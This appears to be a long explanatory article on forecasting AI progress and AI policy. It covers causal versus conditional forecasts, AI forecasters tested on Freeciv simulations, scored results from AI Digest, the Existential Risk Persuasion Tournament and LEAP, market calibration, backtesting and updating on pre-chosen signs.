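
P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X, z) × P(z)

This is another sum over branches, but it uses the overall chance of each level of danger, not its chance in futures where Congress acts. With a law, the risk is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2%, or 7.4%. Without one, it is 14.8%, so the causal forecast correctly shows that the law halves the risk.

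Betting markets have the same problem. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a critique of a proposal to let such markets choose policies, gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels are less likely to die, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. A market on whether a person will die should therefore give lower odds of death to people with high levels, even if vitamin D does nothing. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a hypothetical election in which a society that relied on these markets would make the wrong choice.

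Conditional and causal forecasts agree when chance alone decides who gets the policy. A regulator could choose at random which models get an extra safety audit, but Congress won't decide on a licensing law that way. When the choice isn't random, the forecaster has to include in the branches every important cause that the policy and the outcome share. Ten yes-or-no causes would make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel, though an AI forecaster could handle them fairly easily. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company already tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

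### Testing AI forecasters in a game

The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the systems seemed not to fully understand the idea of a condition. The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

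Part of this work uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight wars. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play it again, which is impossible with real history. This lets them score forecasts of what the change would cause.

In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), language models read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast events up to turn 270. For the causal questions, the researchers turned one civilisation into a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine models in the main comparison forecast the changed game slightly better when told about the change.

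A separate check on Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one. With the change to a republic, its score worsened to 0.360, compared with the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The model was clearly reacting to the change itself and not just to the wording. Lee and colleagues describe these causal tests as demonstrations, so the figures are only a first indication.

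The models also did worse over longer periods. Their average Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, slightly worse than always answering 50%. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion study, examines what happens when a war or a change of regime breaks a trend. At the longest ranges, about half of the treasuries ended up below a level that the model had given them only a 10% chance of falling below. As in the example of four events with a shared cause, the forecasts gave extreme results too little probability.

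*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with newer models, found a similar weakness. It tested 11 models on 11 kinds of change, such as editing a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to its neighbours. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but nearly all misjudged its size so badly that predicting no effect would have been more accurate. Even when a model got the direction right, its estimate was often more than twice the real effect. The models also changed their forecasts about as much for dummy edits, which should have made little or no difference, as for real ones.

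Li and colleagues call the models "competent trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators". The strongest model in one part of the study, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better when it wrote a small simulation of Freeciv and ran it 50 times before answering. Simulating Congress may be harder because nobody can look up the rules that govern its behaviour. Real politicians and companies also adapt to what they expect others to do, while Freeciv's civilisations follow fixed programs.

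A forecaster can use the dummy edit to test an AI system. Before relying on the system's estimate of how a serious incident would affect the licensing law, she can ask how the law's chances would change if the Senate replaced its carpets, which should have no effect. If the forecast moves by several points, she shouldn't trust the estimate for the incident either. Even if the system passes, she should rely on it more for the direction of an effect than for the size, and use past cases to estimate the size.

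### Which method to use

The choice of method depends on who controls the outcome and how far away it is. For a single model, other methods add little to a good scaling experiment. Forecasters usually need at least two methods for questions that involve many actors, and longer-range forecasts depend more on judgement about which branches to include.

| Question | Forecast horizon | Start with | Then check |
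|---|---|---|---|
| One model's loss or test score (single-system prediction) | Months | Curves fitted to small training runs | Whether the data, scaffold and test settings match |
| Best score by any developer (frontier-record question) | Up to about two years | Trend over release dates, on a logit scale | The test's real ceiling and any industry slowdown |
| Industry revenue or computing capacity | One or two years | Growth trend from a current baseline | Whether other starting dates give the same answer |
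| Industry revenue or computing capacity | Three years or more | Growth trend with a chance of breaking | Limits on money, chips and electricity |
| Adoption | Several years | S-shaped curve | Evidence about the ceiling |
| A new law | One to five years | Base rates | Branches for elections and incidents |
| Responses by rival companies or governments | Any | Scenarios and games | The probability of each branch |
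| AGI or its economic effects | Decades | Expert panels | Whether people disagree about capability or about effects |
| The effect of a policy | Any | Causal forecast over the shared causes | Randomised trials or similar past policies |

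## How the two kinds of forecast have scored

AI Digest's survey on AI progress in 2025 offers the most direct comparison of the two kinds of forecast, because the same 421 people predicted benchmark scores, company revenue and public opinion for the end of that year. The benchmark questions asked for the best score by any developer, so they were not predictions about a single system.

AI Digest found most of its respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, and they expected faster progress than most people do. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI reports the respondents' median forecasts and the outcomes. The last column here divides the forecast's error by the error from assuming no change, so a ratio above 100% means the forecast was less accurate than that assumption.

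| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error relative to no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 4% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 6% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 26% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 27% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 43% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 56% |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 786% |

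RE-Bench sets human experts' results at 1, and OSWorld tests simple tasks on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. All five benchmark forecasts did better on this measure than the revenue forecast, although an outdated starting figure caused part of the revenue error. The forecast of public concern did worst, because the median respondent expected concern to more than quadruple and it rose by about two-fifths. Epoch AI suspects that many people picked a small round number.

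The least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench, partly because many respondents wrongly thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. Some may have reasoned the same way about OpenAI's risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", and it did. The ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy also rose, after forecasts of 60% and 65%. (OpenAI had dropped the fourth rating, for persuasion.) The Brier score for those three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

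Forecasters' wider views about AI made little difference to their accuracy. Those who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but were about as accurate overall. Ajeya Cotra, who had used her biological anchors model to forecast transformative AI in the 2050s, came third.

### Three years of the Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tests forecasts over a longer period. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

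AI did much better than either group expected. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (expert knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
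| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

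People may have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated progress on cheap hydrogen because a single laboratory can set a benchmark record, while cheap hydrogen needs equipment makers, investors, power companies and governments to act at about the same time. Forecasts involving many actors are not always too optimistic, however. AI revenue also depends on many people's decisions, and it grew much faster than forecasters expected.

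Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to predict that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

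Simple rules are hard to beat in other fields too. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a 2010 study in which prediction markets outperformed basic statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for film takings. Those percentages understate the markets' usefulness, since the gain for sports was about half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were.

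The institute wanted to know whether accuracy on the early questions would show whose forecasts for 2100 deserve more trust. So far, the correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-run risk have all been close to zero. The results therefore can't settle the disagreement between people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe near 0.1% and those who put it near 20%.

### Todd's forecasts for 2026

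Forecasts of record AI scores can also be badly wrong within 18 months. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and forecast a top FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The record passed 32% before the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026, 62 points above his forecast for the end of that year. The record was at least 24% when he made the forecast, so a forecast of no change would have been at most 70 points too low.

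He also forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, the programming test, would be 23% at the end of 2026. By late 2025 it was already 33% by the Forecasting Research Institute's figures and 53% by his. In both cases he had expected more progress than most of the panel. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In November, according to djbinder, an Anthropic employee proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with the help of Claude models.

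Todd's other forecasts were better. Most panellists expected AI to reach an 80% task time horizon of three hours at the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd forecast six hours, and in October he appeared to be on course. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, which they passed by July. Todd forecast revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies, which he thinks may prove too high.

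Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and so far there have been none. This was easy to predict. GDP and employment seldom change much in 18 months, so someone who knew nothing about AI would have said the same.

### Whether single-system prediction is easier

Developers' forecasts for their own planned models have the best record. Marin predicted its largest model's loss to within 0.2%, and Krajewski and colleagues predicted benchmark scores with an average error of 2 points. Developers might publish only the forecasts that worked, but that can't explain Marin's success, because Marin registered its prediction before the run finished.

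Outsiders who forecast the frontier record have been much less consistent. The two FrontierMath forecasts were made about 12 and 16 months ahead, but the first missed by 0.7 points and the second by 62. So a forecast can be hard even when the measure is clear and there is a public table of results. A developer's big advantage is knowing how much compute the next model will get and how it will be trained, while an outsider has to guess both for several companies.

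Comparing average scores on benchmark questions with average scores on laws can be misleading. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 bills a 5% chance, and one passes. Her Brier score is 0.0475, which looks excellent, but anyone who knew the base rate would have scored the same. A skill score corrects for this:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / simple rule's score)

A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.05 has zero skill if a simple rule would have scored the same. Suppose another forecaster predicts whether models will pass certain benchmark thresholds, and they pass half of them. If his Brier score is 0.15, it is three times as high as the first forecaster's, but always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so his skill is 40%. In an analysis of its own AI questions, Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 on the yes-or-no ones. That is a skill of 17% compared with always answering 50%,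 and it would be lower compared with a rule that used base rates.

Predicting a single system is easier than forecasting developments that involve many actors for a developer with a series of small training runs, but only sometimes easier for anyone else. Forecasts about laws and national economies often have low error because little changes, so to do better than a simple rule, a forecaster has to spot the rare cases in which something does change.

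### One large error or a bad habit

Forecasters disagree about what to learn from the underestimates of AI progress. Some experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten think these were a single correlated failure and expect future errors to be more balanced. Others suspect that the method that usually works best, starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly, misleads people about AI. Reasoning from one big idea, such as scaling laws, may work better in this field.

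Forecasts made at the same time share errors. If the four AI results in the Persuasion Tournament had been independent, they would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If all four happened because AI in general improved faster than expected, they amount to one surprise. The ratio is then between 2 and 4, which favours the experts much less strongly.

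A single failure explains repeated misses less well. A forecaster who has fully accounted for the last surprise should be about as likely to guess too high next time as too low. Yet people underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament and in LEAP's 2025 surveys, and in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If the chance of such a large surprise was one in ten each time, three in a row should happen once in a thousand. The true odds are less extreme, because people remember the misses and because the AI Digest forecasts, made in between, were often close or too high.

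The evidence therefore favours the second explanation, but only for some questions. Cautious forecasts did poorly on benchmarks and revenue but well on GDP and jobs. More caution would also have improved the forecasts of public concern and climate technology. A forecaster should start from the recent trend for benchmark scores and revenue, but can still start from base rates for laws, public opinion and the national economy.

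Making every answer more optimistic about AI progress won't help. The experts told Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecaster instructed to assume fast timelines raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what that assumption implies for each.

### Forecasts that had 25 years to come true

None of these tests lasted more than about three years, and older long-range forecasts are rarely precise enough to score. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a review of past exercises published by Open Philanthropy, found that most gave no probabilities and many were too vague to judge. One example is a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988.

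The main exception is a small study that began in 1988. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts by 13 people from that year and 34 from 1997. Participants gave the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also gave the chance that particular borders would change. They worked quickly, at about one country a minute. These are their Brier scores:

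| Forecast horizon | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The base-rate scores have an unfair advantage because they use the true frequency of change, which nobody knew at the time. Even so, nuclear specialists did much better than the base rate over 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance of going nuclear to the countries that did and 9% to those that didn't. On borders, specialist knowledge made no difference, and by 25 years both specialists and non-specialists were only slightly better than the base rate.

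The study shows that people can sometimes forecast decades ahead, but Tetlock and colleagues warn against generalising from it because they chose topics that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance. A licensing law is a reasonable match for these topics, since it also depends on a government taking a rare and deliberate step, but AI capability is a poor one because benchmark records can change completely in a year.

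One rare event could also have reversed the ranking. The nuclear specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, compared with 13% from the others, and scored better because no war came. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have had a worse Brier score than the others, 0.85 compared with 0.73. Similarly, decades of good scores would not show that forecasters who now give AI catastrophe a very low probability had judged the risk correctly.

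### Calibration a month or more ahead

Prediction markets provide far more data than the 25-year study, though over much shorter periods. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so people read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested this reading on 292 million trades from two markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, by fitting this line:

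logit(actual frequency) = a + b × logit(price)

The prices are calibrated if b is 1 and a is 0, and too close to 50% if b is above 1. On Kalshi, b averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 more than a month before. That early, a contract priced at 70 cents had about a 75% chance of paying out.

Prices for political contracts were less well calibrated. On Kalshi, b was 1.73 for political contracts more than a month from closing, and on Polymarket it averaged 1.31 for political contracts. Le suggests that committed supporters of each side bet against one another and keep the price near 50%.

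The same line can correct a price p, if a is small enough to ignore:

Corrected probability = pᵇ / (pᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ)

If a market priced the licensing law at 20 cents, the formula would give 8% with Kalshi's figure and 14% with Polymarket's. This correction is for market prices, and it applies to a forecaster's own estimate only if her past forecasts were also too close to 50%. It also may not hold for a law four years away, because most of Le's data come from much shorter contracts. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a similar correction based on forecasting bots' own earlier forecasts improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

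*The knowability of the future*, a larger study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, examined about a million resolved questions from four platforms, with forecast horizons from hours to years. Events with a given probability happened at about that rate, even when the forecasts were early. This need not contradict Le, because a good average can hide errors in politics. Michael Gilead, who led the research, told the Israeli newspaper Globes that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics. Le also found sports prices well calibrated in the last week before a contract closed, though less so at longer range. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the larger study did find consistent biases in some highly consequential areas.

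Calibration can hold up over time even as forecasts become less informative. Gilead said accuracy fell for more distant events. In a 2015 study cited by Hindustan Times, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Skill can therefore extend the useful range of a forecast about fivefold, though still to less than a year.

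### Replaying the past

A forecaster can test a method without waiting for results by running a backtest, which applies the method to a past date using only what people knew then. The earlier base-rate estimate for the EU AI Act was a small backtest.

People can test a formula this way, but not their own judgment, because they already know what happened after the chosen date. An AI forecaster can be tested directly if its training data end before that date. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave eight AI models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, on subjects from British GDP to the release of GPT-6. The models could search an archive of news from before that date and a filtered version of the live web.

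The best model's Brier score was about 0.17, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. On 54 questions that were also on Polymarket, the top three models did slightly better than the market price. But on about a quarter of all the questions, the models on average did worse than answering 50%. They sometimes gave more weight to unofficial reports than to newer official statements, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case.

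The hardest part of a backtest is keeping later information out. An old web page may show a new headline in its sidebar, so Wang and colleagues had another AI check each page without seeing the question. It withheld 16% of the pages. When they checked 3,087 pages more carefully, they found 14 that the first check had wrongly let through. At that rate, a model that read 20 pages for one question would have about a 9% chance of seeing later information.

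These questions resolved within months, but testing long-range forecasts against past events is much harder. Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal experiment in which an AI has all knowledge of modern events removed and is then asked to forecast them. A model that knew nothing after 2000 could forecast 25 years ahead and be scored the same day. The score would still show only how well the method worked in one quarter-century, before AI became a major influence on events.

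### Scoring before the outcome

One way to check forecasts without knowing the outcome is to see whether a person's forecasts for different periods fit together. Suppose someone gives a law a 20% chance of passing within five years and a 30% chance within 25. If the yearly chance stayed the same, 20% over five years would become 67% over 25. Her forecasts therefore imply that the yearly chance falls from 4.4% to about 0.7% after the fifth year, and she should be able to explain why.

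Tetlock and colleagues found that people who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening within five years usually raised that probability too little for longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate about which countries would get nuclear weapons. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one group and one subject.

Reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict one another's judgements, doesn't require a known outcome. Suppose two people forecast the median probability that a panel of superforecasters will give to an AI catastrophe by 2100. One says 5% and the other says 1%. If the panel's median is 0.5%, their squared errors are 0.0020 and 0.000025, so the second person scores far better. The organiser has these scores within weeks, and the method rewards people who understand the reasoning of careful forecasters.

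Scoring people on how well they predict other panelists' forecasts doesn't show who is right about catastrophe, because the whole panel could be mistaken. The Persuasion Tournament used scores of this kind, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that people very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. These people's long-range forecasts were unusually extreme, but their short-range ones were not. This is perhaps evidence that they had looked mainly for support for what they already believed.

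### Updating on signs chosen in advance

Tetlock and colleagues complain that debates about forecasting never end because neither side says beforehand what result would change its mind, or by how much. They propose that opponents agree on this in advance. A forecaster working alone can do the same:

1. Write down the current probability and the dates on which to review it.
2. Choose a few signs that will resolve by those dates, each with its own resolution criteria.
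3. For each sign, estimate how likely it is if the outcome will happen and how likely it is if the outcome won't.
4. When a sign resolves, update the probability with the formula below. Count signs with the same cause only once.
5. Score the forecasts of the signs as well. If several unrelated ones miss in the same direction, change the method and not just the number.

The formula is Bayes' rule, written in odds:

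New odds = old odds × P(sign if the outcome happens) / P(sign if it doesn't)

The licensing law starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25. Suppose a committee has a 64% chance of approving a licensing bill by the end of 2027 if a law will be in force by 2030, and a 34% chance if not. These figures match the earlier invented estimates for that vote. If the committee approves a bill, the odds rise to 0.25 × 0.64/0.34, or 0.47, a probability of 32%. If it doesn't, the odds fall to 0.25 × 0.36/0.66, or 0.14, a probability of 12%.

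The second sign is a president in favour taking office in January 2029, with a 77% chance if there is going to be a law and 43% if not. The forecaster can work out all four results now:

| | President in favour | No president in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Committee approved a bill | 46% | 16% |
| No committee approved one | 20% | 5% |

The table treats the two signs as independent given the outcome, which is a simplification because a swing in public opinion could produce both. But because she has written the table down, she can't decide in 2029 that the committee's failure to act never mattered.

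The same rule can show how quickly to abandon a compromise between two trends. Such compromises made many of Todd's forecasts too low. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI's task time horizon is equally likely to double every four months or every seven, and that measurements are typically off by 0.7 doublings. After six months, the fast trend predicts 1.5 doublings and the slow one about 0.9. A measurement of exactly 1.5 raises the probability of the fast trend from 50% to only 60%. After a year, the predictions are 3 and about 1.7, and a measurement of 3 raises the probability to 84%. One new model is therefore weak evidence, but a year of results should remove most of the doubt. Todd had corrected his forecasts by the end of 2025.

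Some questions help to compare forecasters mainly if the answer is yes. One of the Persuasion Tournament's questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A forecaster who trusts the two groups equally should give the experts 90% of the weight if Bostrom says yes by then. If he doesn't, their weight falls only from 50% to 48%, and she will need other questions to choose between the groups.
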